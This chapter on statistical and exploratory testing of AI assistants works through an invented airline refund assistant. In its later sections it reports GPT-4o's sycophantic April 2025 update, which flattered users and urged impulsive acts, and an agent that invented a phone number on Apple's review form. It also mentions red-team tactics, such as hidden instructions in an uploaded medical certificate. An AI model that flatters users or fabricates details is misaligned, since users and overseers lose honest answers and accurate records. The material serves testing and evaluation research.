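By the rule of three, if a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. To support a limit of one in 1,000, the airline needs about 3,000 clean tests. Its stricter limit for refunds sent to a stranger's card, one in 100,000, would take about 300,000.

The 95% describes the procedure. An assistant with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. That doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant meets the limit, because that chance also depends on what the airline knew beforehand.

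*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to public safety benchmarks, which count harmful outputs. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful output, so AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, is large enough. But even if all 520 produce no harmful output, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.57%, nearly six times the airline's limit. Kaur audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

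Kaur also calculates that a clean run of 520 tests is 77% as likely at a failure rate of one in 1,000 as at one in 2,000, so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart. By the same formula, the airline would need about 4,600 clean tests for the result to be ten times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

### When some tests fail

If one test fails, the airline has to find the rate at which one failure or none would occur only 5% of the time:

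(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 4.7/n. The same method works for larger numbers of failures:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Tests needed for a limit of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |
| 12 | 19.4/n | 19,400 |

The airline should choose its row before it starts. Suppose it plans 3,000 tests, sees one failure and extends the run to 4,700. An assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.7% of the time instead of 5%. More extensions would raise that figure further.

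A short test also rejects many good assistants. One that fails once in 2,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, would pass all 3,000 tests only 22% of the time. If the airline runs 19,400 tests and allows up to 12 failures, the same assistant passes 82% of the time, while an assistant that fails at the permitted rate passes only 5% of the time.

If the airline's engineers repair a fault they find, the cautious course is to start the count again, because the earlier clean tests were of the unrepaired assistant. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to the harm it might do.

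### Error bars on small samples

Most testers report a success rate with an error bar. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the standard one, which relies on the fact that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. If a share s of n tests succeed, the 95% interval is

s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n)

For 950 successes in 1,000 tests, this gives 95% plus or minus 1.4 points. For 50 successes in 50 tests, it gives 100% plus or minus 0 points, which wrongly implies that the airline can be certain its assistant never fails.

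Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to its use on small ones. They simulated benchmarks with known success rates and checked how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

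[s + z²/2n ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 50 successes in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely has almost the same lower end. The rule of three gives 94%, slightly higher because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

When the interval includes the required rate, neither "pass" nor "fail" is justified. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, gives a third verdict in this case, "inconclusive". In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 runs the lower end of the interval is 78.9%.

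### Why ten runs of 300 conversations are not 3,000 tests

Running 300 conversations ten times each would take the airline less work than preparing 3,000 different ones, but it would be more likely to miss a rare fault. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains something that always makes the assistant fail, and the assistant never fails otherwise. A sample of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of including no such conversation (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), and repeating the same 300 doesn't lower that chance. With 3,000 different conversations, it falls to 5%.

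Statisticians call such groups of related tests clusters. The cost of clustering depends on how strongly results in the same cluster agree, measured by the intraclass correlation ρ. A value of 0 means that they are unrelated, and 1 means that they are always the same. With m tests per cluster, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives a rough equivalent in independent tests. For ten clean runs of 300 conversations, the results are:

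| ρ | Equivalent independent tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.25 | 923 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

The airline can't calculate ρ from a run without failures, since all the results are the same. It would have to take the value from earlier tests or assume the worst-case value.

Clusters also arise without repeated runs, for instance when several questions concern one passage of text. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. It adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster, and the term is positive if the two results fall on the same side of the average:

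SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

On DROP, a reading test with 588 passages and 9,622 questions, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing many samples from GSM-Symbolic, which makes variants of school mathematics problems from templates. When each sample had 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across samples. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary intervals stayed about as wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

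The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so the 100 clustered problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Clustering mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project had a correlation of about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. The airline therefore has to measure the correlation for its own tests. If it has a language model write ten paraphrases of each of 300 old conversations, the correlation among paraphrases of the same conversation may be closer to GSM-Symbolic's 0.74 than to SWE-bench Verified's 0.04.

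Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are only a few clusters, because the tester has too little information about how clusters differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from a pilot on 15 other questions and used it to widen the ordinary confidence intervals. On the clustered samples, 93 to 98% of the widened intervals contained the true single-run success rate. The correction worked poorly for pass@16, where as few as 76% of the intervals contained the true value.

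Repeated runs do remove some of the randomness from a score. If V is the variance between questions, W is the average variance between runs of the same question, and each of n questions has K runs, then the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n

In an example by Miller, the success rates of questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance between questions (V) is 1/12 and the average variance between runs of the same question (W) is 1/6. Averaging two runs per question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. In Miller's true-or-false version, setting the temperature to zero makes the model answer each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. W falls to zero but V triples to 1/4, so the total variance for a single run is unchanged and repeating the runs no longer reduces it.

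### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether clustering matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions that the benchmark could have been drawn from.

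The steady and erratic assistants from the previous section, both 90% accurate, show why the intervals differ. After ten runs of 300 conversations, the airline would have roughly these intervals:

| | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 90%, exactly | 90% ± 1.1 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 90% ± 3.4 points | 90% ± 1.1 points |

The airline knows exactly how the steady assistant does on these 300 conversations, since its results don't change from run to run. It knows less about other conversations, because a different 300 might have included more of the kinds the assistant gets wrong. The airline's claim is about future customers, so it needs generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough if an engineer only wants to know whether a change has affected the existing tests.

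The common method of dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. More runs per question can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy. NIST shows that generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation, can narrow it further. In a simple version, the chance P that system j answers question i correctly is given by

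ln(P / (1 − P)) = aⱼ − dᵢ

Here aⱼ is the system's ability and dᵢ is the question's difficulty. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, so it can also describe questions outside the benchmark. This greater precision depends on further assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check.

NIST tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mixed model estimated nearly the same accuracies as simpler methods but gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer couldn't assume that the higher-scoring one would do better on new questions. Chemistry questions were the hardest for the language models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to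 how hard the questions were for them.

The analysis also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Their results on the penguin task varied more from question to question, but less when a question was repeated, than their results on the fallacy task. The third benchmark, Global-MMLU Lite, allowed a similar comparison between languages.

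Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark. If the airline's tests don't match its operational profile, a mixed model will estimate the wrong accuracy and put a narrow interval around it.

### Noticing a regression

When the airline changes its prompt or model, it wants to know whether the assistant has become worse. Testers normally accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. They also choose the power, meaning the chance of noticing a real difference of a given size, and 80% is usual. With those settings, and a separate sample for each version, the number of tests per version is

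n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and δ is the difference between them. To tell 85% from 82%, the airline needs 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1476) / 0.03², or about 2,400 tests of each version.

Giving both versions the same tests is more efficient, because a hard conversation is usually hard for both. Only the conversations on which the versions disagree then provide any information about which is better. If they disagree on a share d of the tests, then

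n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (d − δ²) / δ²

Suppose one version succeeds where the other fails on 10% of conversations. If the new version's success rate is three points lower, the old version alone succeeds on 6.5% of all conversations and the new version alone on 3.5%. The airline needs about 860 conversations to detect that drop reliably. With 200 conversations and the same rate of disagreement, it could reliably detect only drops of about six points or more.

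Miller gets a similar figure, 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores and no randomness in their answers. He suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. Collecting more answers per question can partly make up for a smaller benchmark. In his example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

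Regressions in rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose a change raises the rate of wrong refunds from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, or ten more a week. With separate samples, the airline would need about 23,500 conversations per version to detect this increase. With shared tests, it would need at least 7,800, which is enough only if the new version fails on every conversation that the old one did.

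Even a test of the right size misses one in five real regressions at 80% power. A later section describes a regression that a company's tests missed. If the airline tests 100 harmless changes at 5% significance, it should also expect about five false alarms.

### Failure rates too low to show by testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli applied the same arithmetic to much stricter limits in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered systems that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. A system at that limit would run for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures on average. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

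They also considered extrapolating from how reliability improves as engineers remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In their data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less.

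Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test for the same target in about 16 days. The airline's assistant is more like such a system than like a flight computer, because engineers can run thousands of conversations in parallel.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. But they argued that doubts about the harness and the oracle matter more as the number of tests grows. If the airline's oracle catches only half of all refunds to strangers' cards, 300,000 clean tests support a limit of one in 50,000 instead of one in 100,000. The airline also receives only 10,000 refund conversations a week, so collecting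 300,000 real ones would take 30 weeks. It could simulate more customers, but many of their conversations would probably resemble one another.

The two researchers also denied ever setting a fixed limit on what anyone could show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so testers can try to exceed it with evidence other than a longer series of tests without failures.

### Adding evidence from before the test

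Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new tests needed. If the airline has already run 2,000 independent tests of the same assistant without a failure, it needs only 1,000 more. This assumes that the earlier tests still apply, which is less certain after a change of model or prompt. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but not claims strong enough for the most demanding requirements.

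Prior evidence helps most if engineers have reason to believe that a failure is impossible. Suppose they are 90% sure that the airline's payment code blocks every refund to a stranger's card, and think that if it doesn't, such a refund will happen once in 10,000 conversations. After 3,000 clean tests, they should be about 92% sure. They had nearly all of that confidence before testing, so the tests did little to check it. This argument works much better for payment code than for a language model, because ordinary sampling leaves some chance of almost any reply.

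Engineers' prior confidence may be misplaced. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the airline's analysis is wrong, and the failure rate would then be one in 1,000, the expected rate is at least one in 100,000. That is already the highest rate the airline allows for refunds to strangers' cards.

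### Concentrating tests where failures are likely

The invented airline's benchmark already includes extra conversations about death or serious illness, with weights to correct for the excess. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If a conversation x has probability P(x) in real use and Q(x) in the test, a failure in it is weighted by P(x)/Q(x). Conversations about death or illness are 1% of the profile, so if they made up half of the tests, each failure among them would count as one-fiftieth of a failure.

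If the airline knew that every wrong refund came from this 1% of conversations, it would need only about 30 clean tests of them to support its limit. Those tests would show that the assistant fails in at most 10% of such conversations, or at most one in 1,000 conversations overall (10% of 1%). But if the other 99% might also contain failures, the airline would still need about 3,000 clean tests of those.

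*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tries to find likely failures automatically. It starts with a small number of tests, learns which inputs tend to fail, and repeatedly shifts its sampling towards them. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, the estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. The method can underestimate the failure rate if it rarely samples a kind of input that fails. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is of a kind that always causes a failure, but the adjusted sample includes that kind only once in 100,000 tests. Then 3,000 tests have a 97% chance of missing it, in which case the estimate will be too low and the results won't show the error.

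Another approach is to sample replies to a prompt from a deliberately unsafe model, then weight each reply by how likely the model under test would be to produce it. With this method, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, can estimate harmful-output rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas the same number of ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The method works well only if the unsafe model fails in the same ways as the one under test. Calculating the weights also requires output probabilities, which a company renting a model may be unable to get.

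In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model without using a second one, and periodically move effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for failure. This requires a way to recognise such answers early, but an assistant that writes a polite, sensible reply and then sends the money to the wrong card might give no warning.

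*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare failure occurs by breaking it into a series of less rare steps. For example, if one reply in ten is longer than 1,000 words, and one in ten of those is longer than 5,000, then one in 100 is longer than 5,000. The researchers used the method to estimate how often 12 models produced extremely long replies, in some cases with only 200 tests. The method requires failures that vary by degree. The airline could rank overpayments by size, but paying a stranger isn't an extreme form of paying €5 too much. The prompts came from a mathematical construction, and the researchers caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

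Such estimates are hard to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling needs too many samples to be practical. Testers therefore can't easily compare an estimate with a direct count, and have to rely on how well the method estimated the rates of more common failures.

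### Extrapolating from many samples to rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. They estimate the probability that each request will produce the failure, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did. That probability can be well above zero even if the first answer was fine. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of requests.

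The prediction relies on a regularity in the extremes of many distributions. If each request with failure probability p gets the score −ln(−ln p), the highest score should rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a failure probability of 0.1%, and the worst of 1,000 has a failure probability of 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a failure probability of about 5%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

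Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for these requests, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

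A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is acceptable as an early warning, but it isn't accurate enough for the airline's claim because it can't distinguish one wrong refund in 1,000 from one in 100. The forecast is also based on only ten requests, and if the original sample contains none from the most dangerous group, the line may have the wrong slope.

The probabilities are also hard to measure. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a specific piece of text directly from the model. A refund conversation has several steps and can go wrong in many ways, so the airline would have to run each conversation repeatedly instead. A conversation that fails once in 1,000 runs will usually show no failures in 100. The researchers tried repeated runs on a smaller scale, with 100 to 500 answers to each request, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

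The largest assumption is that future requests will come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If the invented airline introduces a new type of ticket next month, a forecast based on this month's conversations will not cover refund requests for that ticket. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distribution changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. Testing on realistic conversations, as in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reduces the mismatch, though Eshra and colleagues note that this method also loses precision when failures are very rare.

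## Exploratory testing and what it adds

Exploratory testers look for faults the invented airline's benchmark doesn't cover. Experienced testers give this work a good deal of structure, though it can look like idle chatting because they choose each test based on the result of the last one.

### A session from start to finish

Testers usually explore in sessions. Jonathan Bach, a software tester, published a way of managing these sessions in 2000, and *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) describes it. Each session has a time limit, often 90 minutes, and a charter that states what to explore and what sort of problem to look for. The tester varies the inputs, reads the outputs closely and takes notes, then goes through them with a test lead in a debrief.

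Exploratory testing has a charter and notes, unlike ad hoc testing, in which people try things as they occur to them. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had worked in 21 teams to build applications that use language models. Manual exploratory testing was the most common approach, followed by ad hoc testing, which typically left no repeatable steps. The students' course taught exploratory testing and graded them on their testing, so professionals may work differently.

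Suppose the invented airline gives a tester this charter: "Explore how the assistant treats angry customers, and look for refunds that change with the customer's tone." She sets up a booking for a married couple on flexible tickets costing €240 each. She writes, "We've been on hold for an hour. My husband can't fly on Friday, so refund his ticket." The assistant apologises, and its reply reads well, but when she checks the payment records, she finds that it has refunded both tickets, for a total of €480.

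This may have nothing to do with anger, but she decides to pursue it. She sends five messages of each kind and notes the results:

| What she changed (invented results) | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 5 |
| Made the message polite | 2 of 5 |
| Wrote "I've been on hold" instead of "We've been on hold" | 0 of 5 |
| Gave the husband's name instead of "my husband" | 1 of 5 |
| Added a child to the booking | 2 of 5, with all three tickets refunded |

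Tone seems to make no difference. She suspects that the word "we" leads the assistant to treat everyone on the booking as cancelling. Five runs are too few to confirm this, because an assistant that failed 40% of the time would still pass all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08).

At the debrief, the test lead agrees that the suspicion is worth checking, and an engineer runs each wording 50 times. The "I" version goes wrong once and the "we" version 19 times, a failure rate of 38% with a Wilson interval from 26% to 52%. The engineer then searches old conversations to find out how many customers this affects. In about 20 a week, one of several passengers cancels and the customer writes "we". At 38%, the assistant would make nearly eight wrong refunds a week in these conversations alone, and the airline allows ten in total.

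The engineer then turns the finding into a regression test. It consists of the conversation, a fresh copy of the booking for each run, and an oracle that requires exactly one refund of €240. Ten runs after each change are enough to detect the fault if it returns at its original rate, because all ten would then pass less than 1% of the time. To show that a repair had brought the failure rate below 1%, the airline would need about 300 clean runs. The engineer also adds a test in which both passengers cancel, since a careless repair might make the assistant refund only one of them.

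### Experiments on ordinary software

Three experiments have compared exploratory testing with test cases written in advance. All three used jEdit, a text editor to which the researchers had added faults. The first was run in 2007, and its 79 students tested for 90 minutes with each method. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) repeated it with 51 students and no time limit. Afzal and colleagues recruited 46 students and 24 practitioners and gave each person 90 minutes. Half of them explored, and the other half had to both write and run their test cases in that time.

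| Experiment | Defects per person, exploring | Defects per person, test cases | Hours exploring | Hours with test cases, including writing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7.04 | 6.37 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 2013 | 5.47 | 6.06 | 4.6 | 19.5 |
| 2014 | 8.34 | 1.83 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The differences in defects found in the first two experiments could be due to chance, and they point in opposite directions. The students spent many hours writing test cases without clearly finding more defects. When time spent writing test cases counted toward the 90 minutes, the exploratory testers found more than four times as many defects. Exploratory testing also led to fewer false reports in both student experiments, though Afzal and colleagues found no significant difference.

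The comparison is somewhat unfair to written test cases, because people can rerun them after every change and the experiments gave no credit for that. In the 2013 experiment, 48 of the 51 students also used their test cases first, so they already knew the program when they started exploring. Developsense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a critique of the 2007 experiment, says the study has serious problems and that writers commonly mistake exploratory testing for a technique. In the two later experiments, both methods used the same techniques, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range, but differed in whether people wrote the tests down first.

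These results carry over only partly to generative AI. A text editor normally does the same thing every time, so a tester who has seen a defect can usually produce it again. The airline's tester needed dozens of runs to isolate hers. Faults in an AI system may also be harder to recognise, because a wrong refund can come with a fluent and courteous reply. *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2012) draws on 12 recorded sessions in which testers thought aloud. The testers relied on their knowledge to design tests and recognise failures, and they found some failures incidentally. Similarly, the airline's tester noticed the €480 only because she knew the fare and looked at the payment records.

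Another difference is that the students ran their test cases by hand, while the airline can run its own automatically every night, which makes the hours spent writing them more worthwhile. The experiments give the airline good reason to start exploring before its benchmark is finished, but no reason to go without a benchmark.

### Single demonstrations and repeated questions

James Bach, who helped make exploratory testing a discipline, thinks generative AI is badly undertested because testing it responsibly costs so much. In *Seriously Testing LLMs* (2025), he calls demonstrations of it "nearly worthless". He objects that enthusiasts show a prompt working once, when he would want to see it 10 or 50 times, and that they rarely examine the output closely. A single success is weak evidence because an assistant that gets one refund in five wrong will still look flawless in 80% of single demonstrations,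 though it will get ten in a row right only 11% of the time.

Bach has developed a procedure for measuring how consistently a model retrieves information from a text. He calls it LARC, for LLM Aggregated Retrieval Consistency. It requires no answer key:

1. Choose a text and a kind of item to find in it, such as people's names.
2. Ask the model N times to list every such item.
3. Combine the lists.
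4. For each item on the combined list, ask the model N times whether it belongs.

A perfectly consistent model would give N identical lists and never reject an item it had listed. If the combined list has m items, the procedure takes N(1 + m) calls to the model. Bach's test on the noun phrases in a press release took 1,420 calls, which would fit ten repetitions and 141 different phrases. Those calls covered one model, one temperature, one prompt and one text. He wanted to run 500 variations, which he estimated would occupy his desktop computer for about a year.

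Bach has reported results from a simpler task. He gave four models a text containing four recipes and asked for the ingredients of the apple pie. He used two versions of the prompt, one of which added an instruction to ignore the other recipes, and several temperatures, for a total of 6,310 prompts. If item i appears on fᵢ of the N lists and the model denies it rᵢ times, his first two measures are

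miss rate = 1 − Σᵢ fᵢ / (mN)

repudiation rate = Σᵢ rᵢ / (mN)

The third measure, ambivalence, is the share of items that the model left out or denied at least once. For example, if ten lists together contain four different items, which appear 10, 10, 8 and 2 times, the miss rate is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. If the model never denies any of them, its ambivalence is 50%.

GPT-4.1 never denied an ingredient that it had listed, while the Llama model denied every one, whatever the prompt or temperature. Most of the models included ingredients from the other recipes unless the prompt told them not to. Gemma denied only egg with the longer prompt, but did so every time, although with the shorter prompt it had listed egg ten times and never denied it. Bach could not explain this. The models are now old, so the rates are out of date. But the longer prompt added no information, and nobody could have predicted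 its effect without running the test.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. A model that listed only flour and confirmed it every time would get a perfect LARC score despite leaving out about a dozen ingredients, because the procedure counts misses only among items the model has named. A model that always added pumpkin and always confirmed it would lose no points for it either. Some denials correct mistakes in the original list. With the shorter prompt, nearly all of Gemma's denials were of ingredients that belonged to other recipes. Inconsistency can also come from the question. The apple pie recipe mentions both "butter" and "unsalted butter", and Bach accepts any count from 12 to 14 ingredients as correct.

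If the question is clear, a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, so the procedure can reveal errors even without an answer key. The invented airline could ask its assistant ten times to list the fees in a new fare rule, then ask about each fee. A contradiction would show a specialist where to look, but the specialist would still have to read the rule.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

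In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to update GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, when the numbers were favourable but its testers were uneasy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review. The company ran safety tests and offline evaluations, which score a model on stored prompts. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their feedback and usage with other users'. Finally, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks".

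The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but in hands-on testing the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its launch tests measured it, and the company decided to go ahead with the launch.

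The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

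OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests also counted these ratings, and a model trained to get good ratings was likely to do well on them, so the good A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed.

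OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. It promised to let concerns like theirs block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. But the testers' impression that something was "slightly off" was too vague for the engineers to measure or fix.

It's also easy to overrate the warning in hindsight. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, doubts that experts' judgments of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about the risk of an update. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. As an illustration, suppose that testers object to 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, and that one update in ten is bad. After an objection, the chance that the update is bad is

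0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

On those figures, OpenAI could easily justify delaying a launch by a few days when a tester was uneasy, but it would be wrong to cancel every such launch. The testers could use the delay to write a charter based on their unease, such as "Find out whether the new model agrees with users more than the old one does." They would send both models messages from users who were mistaken, angry or about to do something rash, and compare the replies. One or two sessions might have been enough to identify the fault.

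### Why two testers can prefer different models

Many users test models in a similarly informal way. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people about "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. Of the 51, 82% had done it, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers recruited them through social media, so the figures don't describe users in general.

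The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons of models from sources such as blogs, forums and video reviews. They concluded that people personalise both their prompts and their criteria for judging the answers, then built an automated version of this process. Language models rewrote coding problems to suit four types of user and judged the answers from each user's point of view. In a comparison of GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, one model's share of wins rose from 3% with the original prompts to 77% with prompts rewritten for a beginner. It was 6% with impersonal rewrites, so rewording alone doesn't explain the change.

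Language models played the judges, so the experiment doesn't show that real beginners would change their minds. But it does suggest how two careful testers could disagree. One tester at the invented airline might imagine a frequent flyer who quotes fare codes, and another a first-time traveller who doesn't know what a booking reference is. They should write down which user they had in mind, or they may end up arguing in the debrief about whose impression is right.

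### Exploring as an adversary

Red teaming is exploratory testing in which the tester acts as an adversary. A red-teamer at the airline tries what a dishonest customer might, rather than a confused one. She might claim that a member of staff had already promised her a refund, or upload a medical certificate containing hidden instructions to the assistant. She still needs a charter and notes, and the airline should turn what she finds into repeatable tests.

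In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people attack AI shopping assistants with and without help from other AI agents. The agents suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With their help, the average success rate of the attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks. But the suggestions also influenced, and sometimes narrowed, what people tried next, and people often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change.

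A red team's success rate depends on the skill of the attackers as well as the weakness of the system. Someone who saw only the results with AI help would think the shopping assistants were more than three times as vulnerable as the results without it suggest. The researchers also interviewed four responsible AI practitioners, who wanted to know what the attacks had covered and whether they could reproduce the successful ones after a repair. They could not learn either from a success rate.

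### Open-world evaluations

Researchers also do exploratory testing by giving an agent a real task and studying what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call such tests open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. These evaluations use a small number of long, messy tasks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs.

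In their first evaluation, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to make a breathing-exercise app, write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a shortcoming of the agent, which had lost track of where it kept its login details.

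A test that checked only whether the app was published would have recorded a success. The logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, although earlier in the run it had asked for help when it needed credentials. The researchers monitored the agent daily but didn't notice this until a later review. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on making and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

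Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what they are measuring, rehearse the set-up, record every intervention, monitor the agent as it works, publish the logs and report the cost. They accept that one success shows little about a typical attempt, and that a handful of runs isn't enough to rank agents, because the variation between one agent's runs may be larger than the difference between two agents' averages. One success can still show that a task is possible, so Bach's verdict on demonstrations is too harsh for anyone who wants early warning of a new ability, though it is right for anyone who wants to know whether an assistant is reliable.

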